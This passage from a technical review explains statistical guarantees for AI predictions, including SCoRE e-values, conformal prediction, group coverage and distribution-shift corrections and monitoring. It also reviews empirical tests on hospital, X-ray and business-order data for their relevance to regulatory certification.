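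Both versions rely on a risk-adjusted e-value, a non-negative number E that SCoRE computes for each new case so that the average of L · E is at most 1, where L is the case's unknown loss. A large E is therefore evidence that L is small. The construction uses the same symmetry as the rank argument. Among n + 1 exchangeable cases, each has an expected share of 1/(n + 1) of the total loss, so its share multiplied by n + 1 averages 1. SCoRE builds E from this share, counting only cases whose predicted loss is below a cut-off that it derives from the data. Because L is unknown, SCoRE computes E for every possible loss from 0 to 1 and uses the smallest result.

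To control marginal deployment risk at α, the model answers when E is at least 1/α. Whenever the model answers, α · E is at least 1, so L is at most α · L · E, and the average of that is at most α. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the rule reduces to counting errors. With 999 calibration scans and a limit of 1%, the model answers a new scan if it was wrong on at most nine of the calibration scans that it rated at least as safe. Bai and Jin show that this version of SCoRE makes the same decisions as conformal risk control.

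To control selective deployment risk, SCoRE has to compare the cases in a batch with one another. It finds the largest number τ such that at least τ cases have an e-value of m/(ατ) or more, where m is the number of cases in the batch and α is the risk limit, and it answers those cases. In a batch of 100 with a limit of 5%, the model could answer 80 cases if each had an e-value of at least 25. To answer only 40, it would need each of those to have an e-value of at least 50.

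Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on three kinds of real data, repeating each test on 100 random splits:

- For drug discovery they used a set of 906 candidate molecules, among others. The loss was an estimate of how hard the molecule is to make, counted only if it turned out to be inactive.
- For intensive care they used 10,000 patient records, and the loss was the squared error in the predicted length of stay.
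- For radiology they used 600 chest X-rays with reports written by an AI model. The loss was a weighted count of missed and false findings, judged against experts' reports on 14 kinds of finding.

In all three tests, the average risk stayed within the target while the model still answered a useful number of cases. The drug test also included a change in the mix of molecules after calibration, which was corrected for by reweighting the calibration cases. SCoRE can prioritize cases where a good prediction is worth more, such as patients with long stays, but this made little difference on the real data.

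In simulations, Bai and Jin compared SCoRE with older methods based on general-purpose error bounds. The older methods also stayed within the limits but answered far fewer cases. Part of the difference arises because they are designed to give a stronger guarantee than SCoRE does, one that holds with high confidence for the particular calibration sample.

SCoRE has two limitations that matter for regulation. With only 100 calibration images, as in the X-ray test, it declines every case if the limit on marginal deployment risk is below 1/101, or about 1%. Selective deployment risk also counts a batch with no answers as having zero loss. A model could decline everything in nine batches out of ten, get 10% of its answers wrong in the tenth, and still have a selective deployment risk of 1%. A regulator who wants 95% confidence in a ceiling on the error rate would still need Learn then Test or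 a single binomial test.

### Why no useful guarantee can hold for every individual

Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, explain prediction sets with a patient, John, who has one of four diseases, A to D. The model returns the set {B, D} at a 95% confidence level, which they take to mean that John has B or D with 95% probability. The 95% is only a marginal guarantee, so the probability that John has B or D could be much lower, but a doctor would probably read it the same way they do.

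To justify the doctor's reading, the method would have to satisfy

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for every combination of features x, where C(X) is the list and Y the true answer. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, trace the proof that this is generally out of reach to papers by Vovk in 2012 and by Lei and Wasserman in 2014. When the answers are numbers, such a guarantee requires the ranges of infinite expected length that Barber and colleagues reported. When they are diagnoses and the features vary continuously, a method that meets the condition in every possible population must, at almost every x, list each possible diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α. For John, each of the four diseases would have to be on the list at least 95% of the time. The average list would have at least 3.8 entries out of four, and would tell the doctor almost nothing.

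The proof uses an imaginary second population, identical to the real one except that everyone whose features are almost exactly John's has disease A. If these people make up one in a billion, a calibration sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none of them. Such a sample could equally have come from either population, so the method treats John the same way in both. In the imaginary population his list must include A at least 95% of the time, so it must in the real one too. The same argument works for B, C and D.

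A similar argument rules out an individual guarantee for abstention. Suppose a rule requires an error rate of at most 1% for every kind of patient the model answers, in any population, and the model answers B for John. In the imaginary population the calibration data look the same, so the model still answers B, and it is wrong about everyone like him. The model can meet the requirement only by almost never answering.

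A method can get around the theorem by making assumptions. If it assumes that similar patients have similar risks, for example, it can learn about John from people who resemble him. Min, Peng and Zou (2026) analyse such methods in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*. They divide the gap between the target and the sets' coverage for a given type of patient into three parts: error in learning the score, chance variation in the calibration sample, and a mismatch between the patient and the cases that set the cut-off. Some methods reduce the mismatch by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new patient, but a narrower focus leaves fewer cases to set the cut-off, so it varies more by chance. Min and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks to zero under certain conditions as the data grow, but a regulator has to judge a model on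 a finite sample and cannot fully check those conditions.

### Guarantees for groups

Mondrian conformal prediction is the simplest way to guarantee set coverage for groups named in advance. It calibrates each group separately, so the rank argument applies within each one. The groups must not overlap.

The groups can depend on the true answer as well as on the patient's features, which matters for rare diseases. If 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer, lists that leave out cancer for all 50 can still reach a set coverage of 95%, as long as the other 950 lists include the true diagnosis. Calibrating by diagnosis prevents this, because the method finds one cut-off from the cancer cases and another from the healthy ones. A new patient's diagnosis is unknown, so the method compares the score for each possible diagnosis with the cut-off for that diagnosis.

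Mondrian groups quickly become too small. Five age bands, two sexes, six ethnic groups and four types of scanner make 240 combinations. For 99% set coverage, each combination needs at least 99 calibration cases, or 23,760 in total if the cases are spread evenly. They never are, so the actual total would be higher. It would be easier to guarantee set coverage for women, for people over 65 and for each ethnic group without guaranteeing it for every combination. Because these groups overlap, Barber and colleagues gave a person in several groups the longest of the lists that those groups' cut-offs produce. This preserves the guarantee for each group but makes some lists longer than necessary.

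Gibbs and colleagues (2023) let the cut-off vary from patient to patient instead. The cut-off for a woman of 70 might combine one amount for women with another for people over 65. Their method finds these amounts by quantile regression, which fits a chosen percentile of the scores as ordinary regression fits an average. It can also use smoother functions of the features than group membership, but it must solve a new regression for every patient.

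Kandinsky conformal prediction, which Bairaktari and colleagues named after Wassily Kandinsky's overlapping circles, needs only one regression for all patients. Its groups can overlap and can depend on both features and true answers. Membership can also be partial, which is useful when a hospital hasn't recorded patients' ethnicity and can only estimate it. The method aims to make

E[w(X, Y) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))]

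close to zero for every group, where w is the degree of membership and 1{Y ∈ C(X)} equals 1 if the list contains the true answer. With d groups and n calibration cases, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as much data. A lower bound that Areces and colleagues proved in 2024 implies that no method can achieve a better rate in general. In their tests on income prediction and toxic comments, Kandinsky came closest to the target across groups.

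The theorem still isn't a practical certificate, because its bound contains a constant whose value the paper doesn't state, and even the part that a regulator can compute is loose. With 10,000 calibration cases, a 90% target and 95% confidence, one term alone allows an error of 2.7 percentage points in the quantity above. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, that is an error of 27 points in the group's own set coverage. Calibrating separately on the group's 1,000 cases would usually bring its coverage within two points of the target. Kandinsky may perform far better than its worst case, but a regulator would have to test each group directly to find out.

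The same is true of abstention. A regulator could name 20 patient groups and require a selective risk of at most 1% in each. To show with 95% confidence that all 20 ceilings hold, the manufacturer could divide the 5% chance of failure equally among them. Each group would then need 597 answered cases without an error, or 11,940 in total if the groups don't overlap. Overlap reduces the number of labels needed, because one patient can count towards several groups.

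Even then, the certificate would not give any patient their own error rate. A woman of 70 with diabetes might belong to three groups whose error rates are all below 1%. If older diabetic women are rare in each of those groups, the model could be wrong about most of them without breaching any ceiling. The regulator could add them as a separate group if someone notices the problem and there are enough labelled cases. A rule meant to protect each person would also need another safeguard, such as a right to ask for a human decision even when the model is confident.

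## Proofs about data that change after certification

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Statisticians have extended the guarantees to changing data, but each extension needs something extra, such as knowledge of how the cases have changed, a limit on how far they can change, or the true outcome soon after each prediction.

### Three kinds of change

In covariate shift, the distribution of features, p(x), changes, but the probability of each outcome given those features, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a clinic that opens a branch near a retirement home will see more 75-year-olds, but a 75-year-old with a given scan is as likely to have cancer at one branch as at the other.

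In label shift, some outcomes become more or less common, so p(y) changes, but people with a given outcome look the same as before, so p(x | y) does not. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) consider this a reasonable assumption where diseases cause symptoms. Their example is a model trained in ordinary conditions and then used in a pandemic.

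In concept shift, the link between features and outcomes changes. After a large factory closes, applicants with the same income and repayment history may default more often than they used to. (Label shift also alters p(y | x), but Bayes' rule gives the new value to anyone who knows how common each outcome has become.)

Real changes often combine all three. In a second paper, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that an epidemic makes a disease more common while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. Neither of the two simpler assumptions holds in that case.

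### How the error rate can rise while the model stays the same

Suppose a model answers 1,000 scans, of which 950 are easy and 50 are hard. It is wrong on 0.5% of the easy scans and 10.5% of the hard ones, so it makes 4.75 + 5.25 = 10 errors on average, and its selective risk is 1.0%. At another hospital, 300 of the 1,000 answered scans are hard. The model now makes 3.5 + 31.5 = 35 errors on average, for a selective risk of 3.5%. The risk rose only because more of the scans are hard, since the model is as accurate as before on each type.

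A shift can also lower the error rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 answered scans were hard, the selective risk would be 0.6%. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, give a simulated example with prediction ranges. They calibrated the ranges for 90% coverage on 500 cases whose feature x was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outcomes varied more at higher x. When they tested the ranges on cases with mostly low x, coverage rose to 94.6%. The ranges extended 2.51 units either side of zero, when 2.13 would have been enough. An outdated threshold can similarly waste experts' time by making a model decline cases it could safely answer.

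Separate guarantees for each group protect against changes in the mix of groups. If the manufacturer had certified an error rate of at most 1% for easy scans and for hard scans separately, no mix of the two could push the overall rate above 1%. The model in the example is wrong on 10.5% of the hard scans it answers, so it would have to decline many more of them to get that certificate. Bairaktari and colleagues extend group guarantees to prediction sets and to shifts that affect both features and outcomes, provided that groups or weights named in advance can describe the shift.

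### A bound on the damage

How much can a shift of a given size cost? The usual measure of size is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The two hospitals are 0.25 apart, because hard scans make up 5% of answers at one and 30% at the other. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved that the loss of set coverage is at most

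Σ wᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ), summing over the n calibration cases.

Here Z is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, Zⁱ is Z with the new case and calibration case i swapped, and d is the total variation distance between the distributions of Z and Zⁱ. The weights wᵢ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance. Ordinary conformal prediction sets them all to 1.

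If the cases are independent and each calibration case's distribution is a distance t from the new one's, then d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most 2t − t². With t = 0.25 this is 0.44, so sets with a 90% target could in principle cover only 46% of new cases. A simpler argument gives a better limit when all the calibration cases come from one population. By the definition of total variation distance, no event can be more than 25 percentage points more likely at the second hospital, so coverage cannot fall by more than 25 points. By the same argument, the selective risk cannot exceed 26%, and it was actually 3.5%.

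A regulator usually cannot compute even this loose limit. The distance depends on the joint distribution of features and outcomes among future patients, which nobody knows at certification. Estimating it later would take many labelled cases from the new population, which the regulator could use to measure the error rate directly. Barber and colleagues prove a tighter version that compares only the model's prediction errors, not the full data, but computing those errors also requires the true outcomes. The bound is also poorly suited to strict targets because it adds the distance to the error rate. With a 1% ceiling, a distance of 0.01 doubles the error rate the bound allows.

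The weights are more useful in practice, because a hospital can give recent cases more weight without knowing exactly how its patients are changing. Barber and colleagues suggest multiplying the weight by a constant such as 0.99 for each step back in time. If the population changes suddenly, by any amount, the loss of coverage 300 cases later is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 points. On Australian electricity data, this weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%, close to the 90% target. But with this weighting, all the past cases together count for slightly less than 99 cases, so a hospital that wanted 99% set coverage would have to list every possible answer for every patient. Barber and colleagues also acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if new patients bear no resemblance to earlier ones.

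### Reweighting old cases to resemble new ones

If the shift is known to be a covariate shift, the manufacturer can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by the likelihood ratio

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

which is how common its features are in the new population divided by how common they were in the old one. In the hospital example, each hard scan gets a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6 and each easy scan a weight of 0.70/0.95 = 0.74. The weighted error rate on the old scans is then 3.5%, the correct figure for the new hospital. Reweighting doesn't make the model more accurate, but it tells the manufacturer to raise the threshold before anyone is harmed.

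Conformal prediction uses the same weights to choose its cut-off. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with an artificial covariate shift. The shift reduced the average coverage of ordinary prediction ranges from 90.2% to 82.2%, and weighting with the true ratio restored it to 90.8%. But weighting also made coverage vary more between random splits, because a few heavily weighted cases dominated the calculation. By a common rule of thumb, the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², so 1,000 answered scans from the first hospital count as only 432 at the second.

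A certificate with a confidence level can require even more data. One valid method is rejection sampling, which draws a smaller sample from the old one so that it resembles the new population. The manufacturer keeps each old case with probability w(x)/B, where B is the largest weight. With B = 6, it keeps every hard scan and about 12% of the easy ones, or about 167 scans out of 1,000, and can then apply the binomial bound to those. To get 299 answered cases, it would need to start with about 1,800.

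A tiny group of cases can determine how much a shift weakens some guarantees. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a shift that makes cases in one region about 21 times as common as before and cases everywhere else 0.99 times as common. These ratios imply that the region holds about one in 2,000 of the old cases and one in 100 of the new ones. By the rule of thumb, weighting loses less than a fifth of the data, yet under some bounds the calibration set counts as if it were 21 times smaller. The paper compares several methods and determines which gives the narrowest valid sets for a given shift.

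In practice nobody knows the likelihood ratio, so the manufacturer has to estimate it. A common approach is to train a classifier to tell old scans from new ones, which requires no diagnoses. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives a scan a 75% chance of being new, its weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Small errors in probabilities near 100% produce large errors in the weights. *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating the whole ratio, a task that is especially hard for images. Its method learns a cut-off that varies with the features, using labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones. The coverage guarantee includes an error term that shrinks with more data, so it is weaker than the exact guarantee for a known ratio.

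Weighting cannot help with patients who have no counterpart in the calibration data. If the first hospital never scanned children, the ratio for a child has a zero in the denominator. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) declines such cases. It uses kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that bring the old cases' averages on many features close to those of the new cases, and caps each weight so that no single case dominates. In the selective version, each new case also gets a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far it is included. The user sets the minimum share of new cases to keep, and the method drops those that the old data cannot match.

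On tests with drug-like molecules, the method cut the gap between actual and target coverage by more than half compared with earlier approaches. But its theoretical bound is too loose for a certificate. One term alone is (5 + √(½ · ln(1/δ)))/√n, where n is the effective sample size. At 95% confidence and an effective sample size of 10,000, this term allows a coverage error of 6.2 percentage points, before counting any mismatch between old and new cases. The coverage result also applies only to the cases the method keeps. If a new hospital differs from the old one because it treats children, the method rejects the children's cases, and those patients get no help from the model.

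### Correcting for outcomes that become more common

Label shift allows a similar correction, with weights w(y) = q(y)/p(y) that depend on the outcome instead of the features. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues presents both corrections as uses of the same method. The outcomes in the new population are unknown, which makes the weights harder to calculate, but a hospital can sometimes infer how common a disease is from the model's answers.

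Suppose a model flags 90% of patients who have a disease and 5% of those who do not. When 10% of patients had the disease, the model flagged 13.5% of all patients, and it now flags 22%. If q is the new share of patients with the disease, then 0.9q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.22, so q is 20%. Patients with the disease should therefore get a weight of 0.2/0.1, or 2, and the others a weight of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Podkopaev and Ramdas used an estimator of this type, Black Box Shift Estimation, on wine-quality data. Prediction sets with the true weights came close to their target coverage, and those with estimated weights fell slightly short.

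The proof gives the exact guarantee only when the true weights are known. With estimated weights, it guarantees the right coverage only as the amount of data approaches infinity. The calculation also fails if the assumption is wrong. A new scanner that makes healthy tissue look suspicious could raise the share of flagged patients from 13.5% to 22% as well, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that the disease had become twice as common.

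### Planning for the worst case

Instead of estimating the shift, a manufacturer could declare in advance how large a shift it wants to withstand. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, build prediction sets that keep their coverage for every population within a chosen distance ρ of the original one. Their distances, called f-divergences, compare how likely each case is under the two populations. For one of them, the chi-squared divergence, an event with probability e in the original population can have a probability of at most

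e + √(2ρ · e · (1 − e))

in any population within distance ρ, as long as this is below 1. The formula makes no assumption about the kind of shift, so it covers concept shift as well.

The second hospital is at a distance of about 0.66 from the first, so with an e of 1%, the formula gives a worst-case error rate of 12.4%. The rate at the second hospital is only 3.5%, but the formula has to allow for a population made up largely of patients the model gets wrong. To guarantee a worst-case rate of 1%, the manufacturer would need an original selective risk of about 0.0075%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 40,000 answered cases without an error.

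*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) makes such sets less conservative by treating changes in the features separately from changes in the relationship between features and outcomes. Someone still has to choose how much change to allow. Cauchois and colleagues suggest estimating a plausible amount from variation within the existing data, and describe their approach as well motivated but heuristic. A regulator could set ρ, but would find it hard to explain to a hospital what a value of 0.66 means. A list of specific changes, such as "up to 30% hard cases", would be easier to understand and check.

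### Adjusting after every case

A system that learns the true outcome soon after each prediction can correct itself without any assumptions about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the permitted miss rate after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate used to build the set for case t, and errₜ is 1 if that set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how quickly the method reacts. With a target of 10% and a γ of 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel out one miss.

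Gibbs and Candès proved that after T cases the actual miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

If αₜ falls below 0, the set includes every answer and cannot miss, so αₜ rises. If αₜ goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its net change over T cases equals γ times the difference between the expected and actual number of misses, so that difference must also stay small. The proof holds wherever the data come from.

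The bound is weak over short periods. With the settings above it equals 181/T, so it takes 18,100 cases to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target. For a model that makes one prediction per trading day, that is about 72 years. The guarantee also covers only the average over time, so misses can cluster. A 10% target allows 100 misses over 1,000 trading days, and these could be 40 misses in 940 calm days and one on every day of a 60-day crisis.

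Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily changes in stock volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, sets with a fixed α failed badly for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, while the adaptive sets' coverage stayed within the range expected from chance. However, Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over windows of 500 trading days, about two years. Twenty misses in a row would be a disastrous month for a bank but would lower that average by only four percentage points.

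Later work has improved the method over shorter periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves bounds on short-term performance that adapt to the size of the shift. These bounds need fewer assumptions than the original short-term results but still require the scores to vary smoothly. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) corrects past prediction errors as the model learns, so the sets adapt sooner, but it still guarantees coverage only as a long-run average.

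The need for prompt outcomes rules out many uses that regulators care about. A stock's volatility is known the next day, but a borrower may default years after taking out a mortgage, and a cancer that a model missed may also take years to appear. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

The method also controls set coverage, not selective risk. A manufacturer could adapt it by raising the confidence threshold after each wrong answer and lowering it slightly otherwise. The same argument would then bound wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those the model declined. The error rate among answered cases could still be much higher, as with SCoRE's marginal deployment risk.

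### Watching for a shift

A regulator could instead keep the original certificate and require an alarm when it stops being valid. Repeating an ordinary statistical test causes too many false alarms. Polson and Zantedeschi simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin and tested for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, each time with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. At least one of the five tests gave a false alarm in 16.5% of runs. A method designed for continuous monitoring gave one in 3.1%.

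Methods of this kind work like a gambler betting against the claim that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and can never go into debt. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, so the gambler's wealth is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next bet equals its current value. The chance that it ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, so an alarm set to sound at 20 units has at most a 5% chance of sounding falsely over the whole life of the system.

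*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses conformal prediction to bet against exchangeability. The method ranks each new case by how unusual it is compared with earlier ones. If the cases are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so the bets profit only when some ranks start to appear too often. After a long stable period, though, the betting capital may be close to zero and need a long time to recover. The paper therefore also adapts two classical procedures, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, to raise an alarm sooner after a change.

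These tests can also raise an alarm over a harmless shift, such as a fall in the number of hard scans. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on the error rate. Their procedure computes an upper confidence limit for the original error rate and a lower one for the current rate, and warns the user when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The limits remain valid under continuous monitoring, even if the population keeps drifting. The user can also replace the original rate with a fixed ceiling, which suits a regulator better.

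A simple version for a 1% ceiling on selective risk multiplies the gambler's wealth by 3.5 for each wrong answer and by 0.965/0.99, or about 0.975, for each right one. At an error rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3.5 + 0.99 × 0.975 = 1, so the bet is fair. Each multiplier is an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the claim is true. If the error rate rises to 3.5%, the average number of checked answers needed for wealth to grow from 1 unit to 20 is between 156 and 222.

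If experts check only one answer in ten, the model gives between 1,560 and 2,220 answers before the alarm, 55 to 78 of them wrong. If diagnoses take six months to confirm, the alarm comes another six months later, and the model keeps answering in the meantime. This bet is nearly useless for detecting smaller changes. At an error rate of 2%, double the ceiling, the gambler's wealth has no tendency to grow, so a practical monitor would split the money across several bets.

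A long good record hides a recent decline if the monitor averages over the model's whole history. If the error rate is 1% over 10,000 checked answers and then rises to 3.5%, the overall average reaches 2% only after another 6,667 checked answers. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and sounding the alarm when any test detects a problem. With this method, false alarms become inevitable over a long enough period, and the user can control only how often they occur.

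Checking answers is expensive, so manufacturers would prefer to monitor the scans alone. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a way to do this using a second model that estimates the first one's errors. The monitor raises an alarm when cases with a high estimated error become significantly more common. In tests, it detected many kinds of harmful shift while controlling false alarms. In the hospital example, such a monitor could detect the rise in hard scans without using any diagnoses.

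But no method of this kind can detect a pure concept shift. Suppose a lender receives the same mix of applications before and after the factory closes, and only the default rate changes. The model gives the same answers with the same confidence, and so does any second model that uses the applications. Every statistic computed from the applications has the same distribution as before, so an alarm is no more likely. Only the repayment records can show the difference, and the lender may have to wait years for them.

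## Tests on changed data and on different groups of people

The proofs show when a guarantee can fail, but not how badly it fails when the data change. To measure that, researchers calibrate a model on one set of cases and test it on cases from a later period or another hospital.

### Eight models in the same pandemic

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied conformal prediction using business orders from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each of eight tasks, a model predicted one detail of an order, such as its payment terms. The models were gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Lee trained them on orders placed before February 2020. He calibrated prediction sets with a 90% target on half of the orders from February to July 2020, then measured set coverage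 on the other half and on orders placed after July. The table gives averages over 50 training runs per task.

| Detail predicted | Possible answers | Reliance on top feature | Coverage, February–July | Coverage after July | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 54.2% | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 50.7% | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 |
| Sales group | 459 | 47.3% | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 |
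| Shipping point | 69 | 48.8% | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 28.9% | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 |
| Plant | 35 | 23.9% | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 23.7% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 |
| Sales office | 25 | 42.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Each calibration sample had more than 35,000 orders, so chance variation in sampling can't explain the losses in coverage. Coverage for sales groups was below 90% even before August. Lee attributes this to the 459 possible answers, but the conformal guarantee doesn't depend on the number of answers. The calibration half came earlier than the other half, so a change during those six months seems a more likely cause.

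The models for shipping conditions and sales groups relied most on the order's document number. New orders get new numbers, so almost none of the values in the training data appeared again. The sales office model could also use the sales organization, which changed much less. Where coverage fell sharply, the prediction sets also got smaller. An abstention rule based on set size would therefore have let these models answer more often just as they became unreliable.

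Three standard shift detectors flagged a shift in all eight tasks. However, the strength of their signals had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation). The detectors compare old and new inputs without accounting for which inputs the model depends on.

Lee proposes a different warning sign, which a manufacturer can compute before release. SHAP values divide each prediction into contributions from the individual features. If φⱼ is the average size of feature j's contribution and φ₁ is the largest of these averages, the measure is

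C = φ₁ / Σφⱼ.

This is the "reliance on top feature" in the table. Its rank correlation with the loss of coverage was 0.83 across the eight tasks and 0.85 after Lee added eight datasets from other fields. Lee suggests treating a model as vulnerable if C is above 40%, unless it has a stable second feature to rely on.

Lee counts two false positives at the 40% threshold, the sales office and shipping point tasks. But the paper elsewhere defines a task as at risk if it loses more than 15 points, and shipping point lost 18.5, so the warning was right by that definition. The threshold then gives one false alarm across all 16 tasks and misses one failure, on network intrusion data.

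The evidence for the measure is weaker than the correlations suggest. Lee chose the threshold using the original eight tasks, and four of the eight added datasets had no real shift, so coverage should have held on those four regardless of C. The measure also worked much less well for other kinds of model, with correlations of 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for neural networks. None of the eight original tasks is medical, so the size of the drops can't be used to predict what would happen in a hospital.

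Attempts to restore coverage had mixed results. Gibbs and Candès's adaptive method recovered 48 to 72 percentage points of coverage on the three worst tasks, but its prediction sets for sales groups contained 74% to 89% of all possible answers. Retraining every quarter raised coverage by 19 points for shipping conditions but barely raised it for sales groups.

### Across hospitals and clinics

Medical models can fail just as badly. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tests models that detect chronic kidney disease. Their prediction sets were supposed to contain the correct answer for 90% of patients, but did so for only 22% to 25% of patients from MIMIC, a database from one American hospital. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of these patients and were wrong about roughly three quarters of them. If the hospital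 had let these two models answer whenever the set had one entry, they would have abstained for almost no patients.

Other models lose very little coverage. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) predicts deaths from sepsis using gene activity, and holds out each of four patient cohorts in turn. A simple model based on pathways, which are sets of genes that work together, averaged 91.0% coverage against a 90% target. Models that used individual genes fell well short of the target, although they ranked patients by risk competitively, so a hospital can't infer from a good ranking that coverage will hold. Calibrating on patients from the new cohort brought coverage back close to the target for every type of model.

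A study with far more hospitals, *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026), found smaller errors, but also a problem with how researchers usually report them. The team predicted deaths in intensive care from first-day records. They used 106,488 records from 82 hospitals, and 58,879 patients from six care units of a single hospital. For each test, they picked a measurement that some sites record much more often than others and compared patients with and without it on file.

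With one cut-off for everyone and a 90% target, coverage in the worse of the two groups missed the target, above or below, by an average of 2.9 to 4.0 percentage points across hospitals and 5.8 to 8.3 points across care units, depending on the model. Calibrating the two groups separately reduced these gaps to between 1.7 and 2.6 points across hospitals and between 2.9 and 5.2 across units. Dividing patients into three groups by predicted risk produced even smaller gaps in five of the six comparisons.

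All of these figures pool patients from every test site, which can hide large errors. Suppose that, for patients with no urine output on record, coverage is 95% among 800 patients at one hospital and 70% among 200 at another. The sets contain the truth for 760 + 140 = 900 of the 1,000 patients, which meets the target even though the second hospital is 20 points short. When You et al. scored each hospital on its own, the benefit of calibrating the two groups separately shrank for all three types of model, and for one it became a loss. A regulator should therefore ask for results from each hospital as well as the total.

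*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) tested prediction sets from networks trained to find tumours in small tiles cut from microscope slides. On new tiles from the three clinics that supplied the training data, the networks were right 97.6% of the time and the prediction sets met their coverage targets. The sets missed those targets at two other clinics, and also at the original clinics when only the proportion of tumour tiles was changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled tiles from the other two clinics restored coverage.

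The collection comes from only 50 slides. Tiles from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner, so 1,000 tiles provide much less information than 1,000 patients would. A hospital that wants a guarantee for its future patients would have to collect labeled data from many different patients.

Mehrtens and colleagues also tried the selective method that Angelopoulos and Bates recommend, which bounds the error rate among answered cases. As the networks declined more tiles, the accuracy the method could guarantee eventually fell, because too few answered calibration tiles remained. With 10,000 calibration tiles instead of 1,000, it could guarantee higher accuracy.

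Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, let a network abstain on individual findings in chest X-rays. One of their two rules for abstaining uses entropy, which is highest when the network gives a finding a probability of 50%. A 2026 article in *Scientific Reports* appears to be the final version of the study, and Yesil (2026) summarizes its results in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*. The network answered 70% of the time and left the rest to radiologists. This raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on patients with a finding and on those without it, by 7 to 9 points for each of four conditions. The error fell by 25% to 36%. Abstention still helped when the researchers trained the network on one X-ray collection and tested it on another.

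Based on those figures, the balanced error among answered cases was still between about 12% and 27%. Abstention improved the network, but its error remained far above a 1% ceiling. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a one-third cut in errors for a model that would fail any strict certification.

### Strict limits and meaningless images

In their 2024 comparison of 18 selective methods, Pugnana and colleagues also tested the methods under strict error limits and on inputs that make no sense. The networks they used are now dated, but the two weaknesses they found are not specific to old networks.

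For the strict limits, they used Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, allowing a 0.1% chance of failure. They set each limit at a tenth of the error rate of always guessing the most common answer. The method with the best overall ranking, which averages the confidence of several networks, answered about 48% of cases, and its error rate averaged about a third of the limit. The worst method's error rate averaged almost three times the limit.

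This test involved no shift, so the guarantee should have held. One plausible explanation is that the procedure always returns a threshold and a bound, even when no threshold meets the target. The bound can then be above the target, and a user who looks only at the threshold won't notice. A certificate should state the bound the procedure computed, not the target the manufacturer entered.

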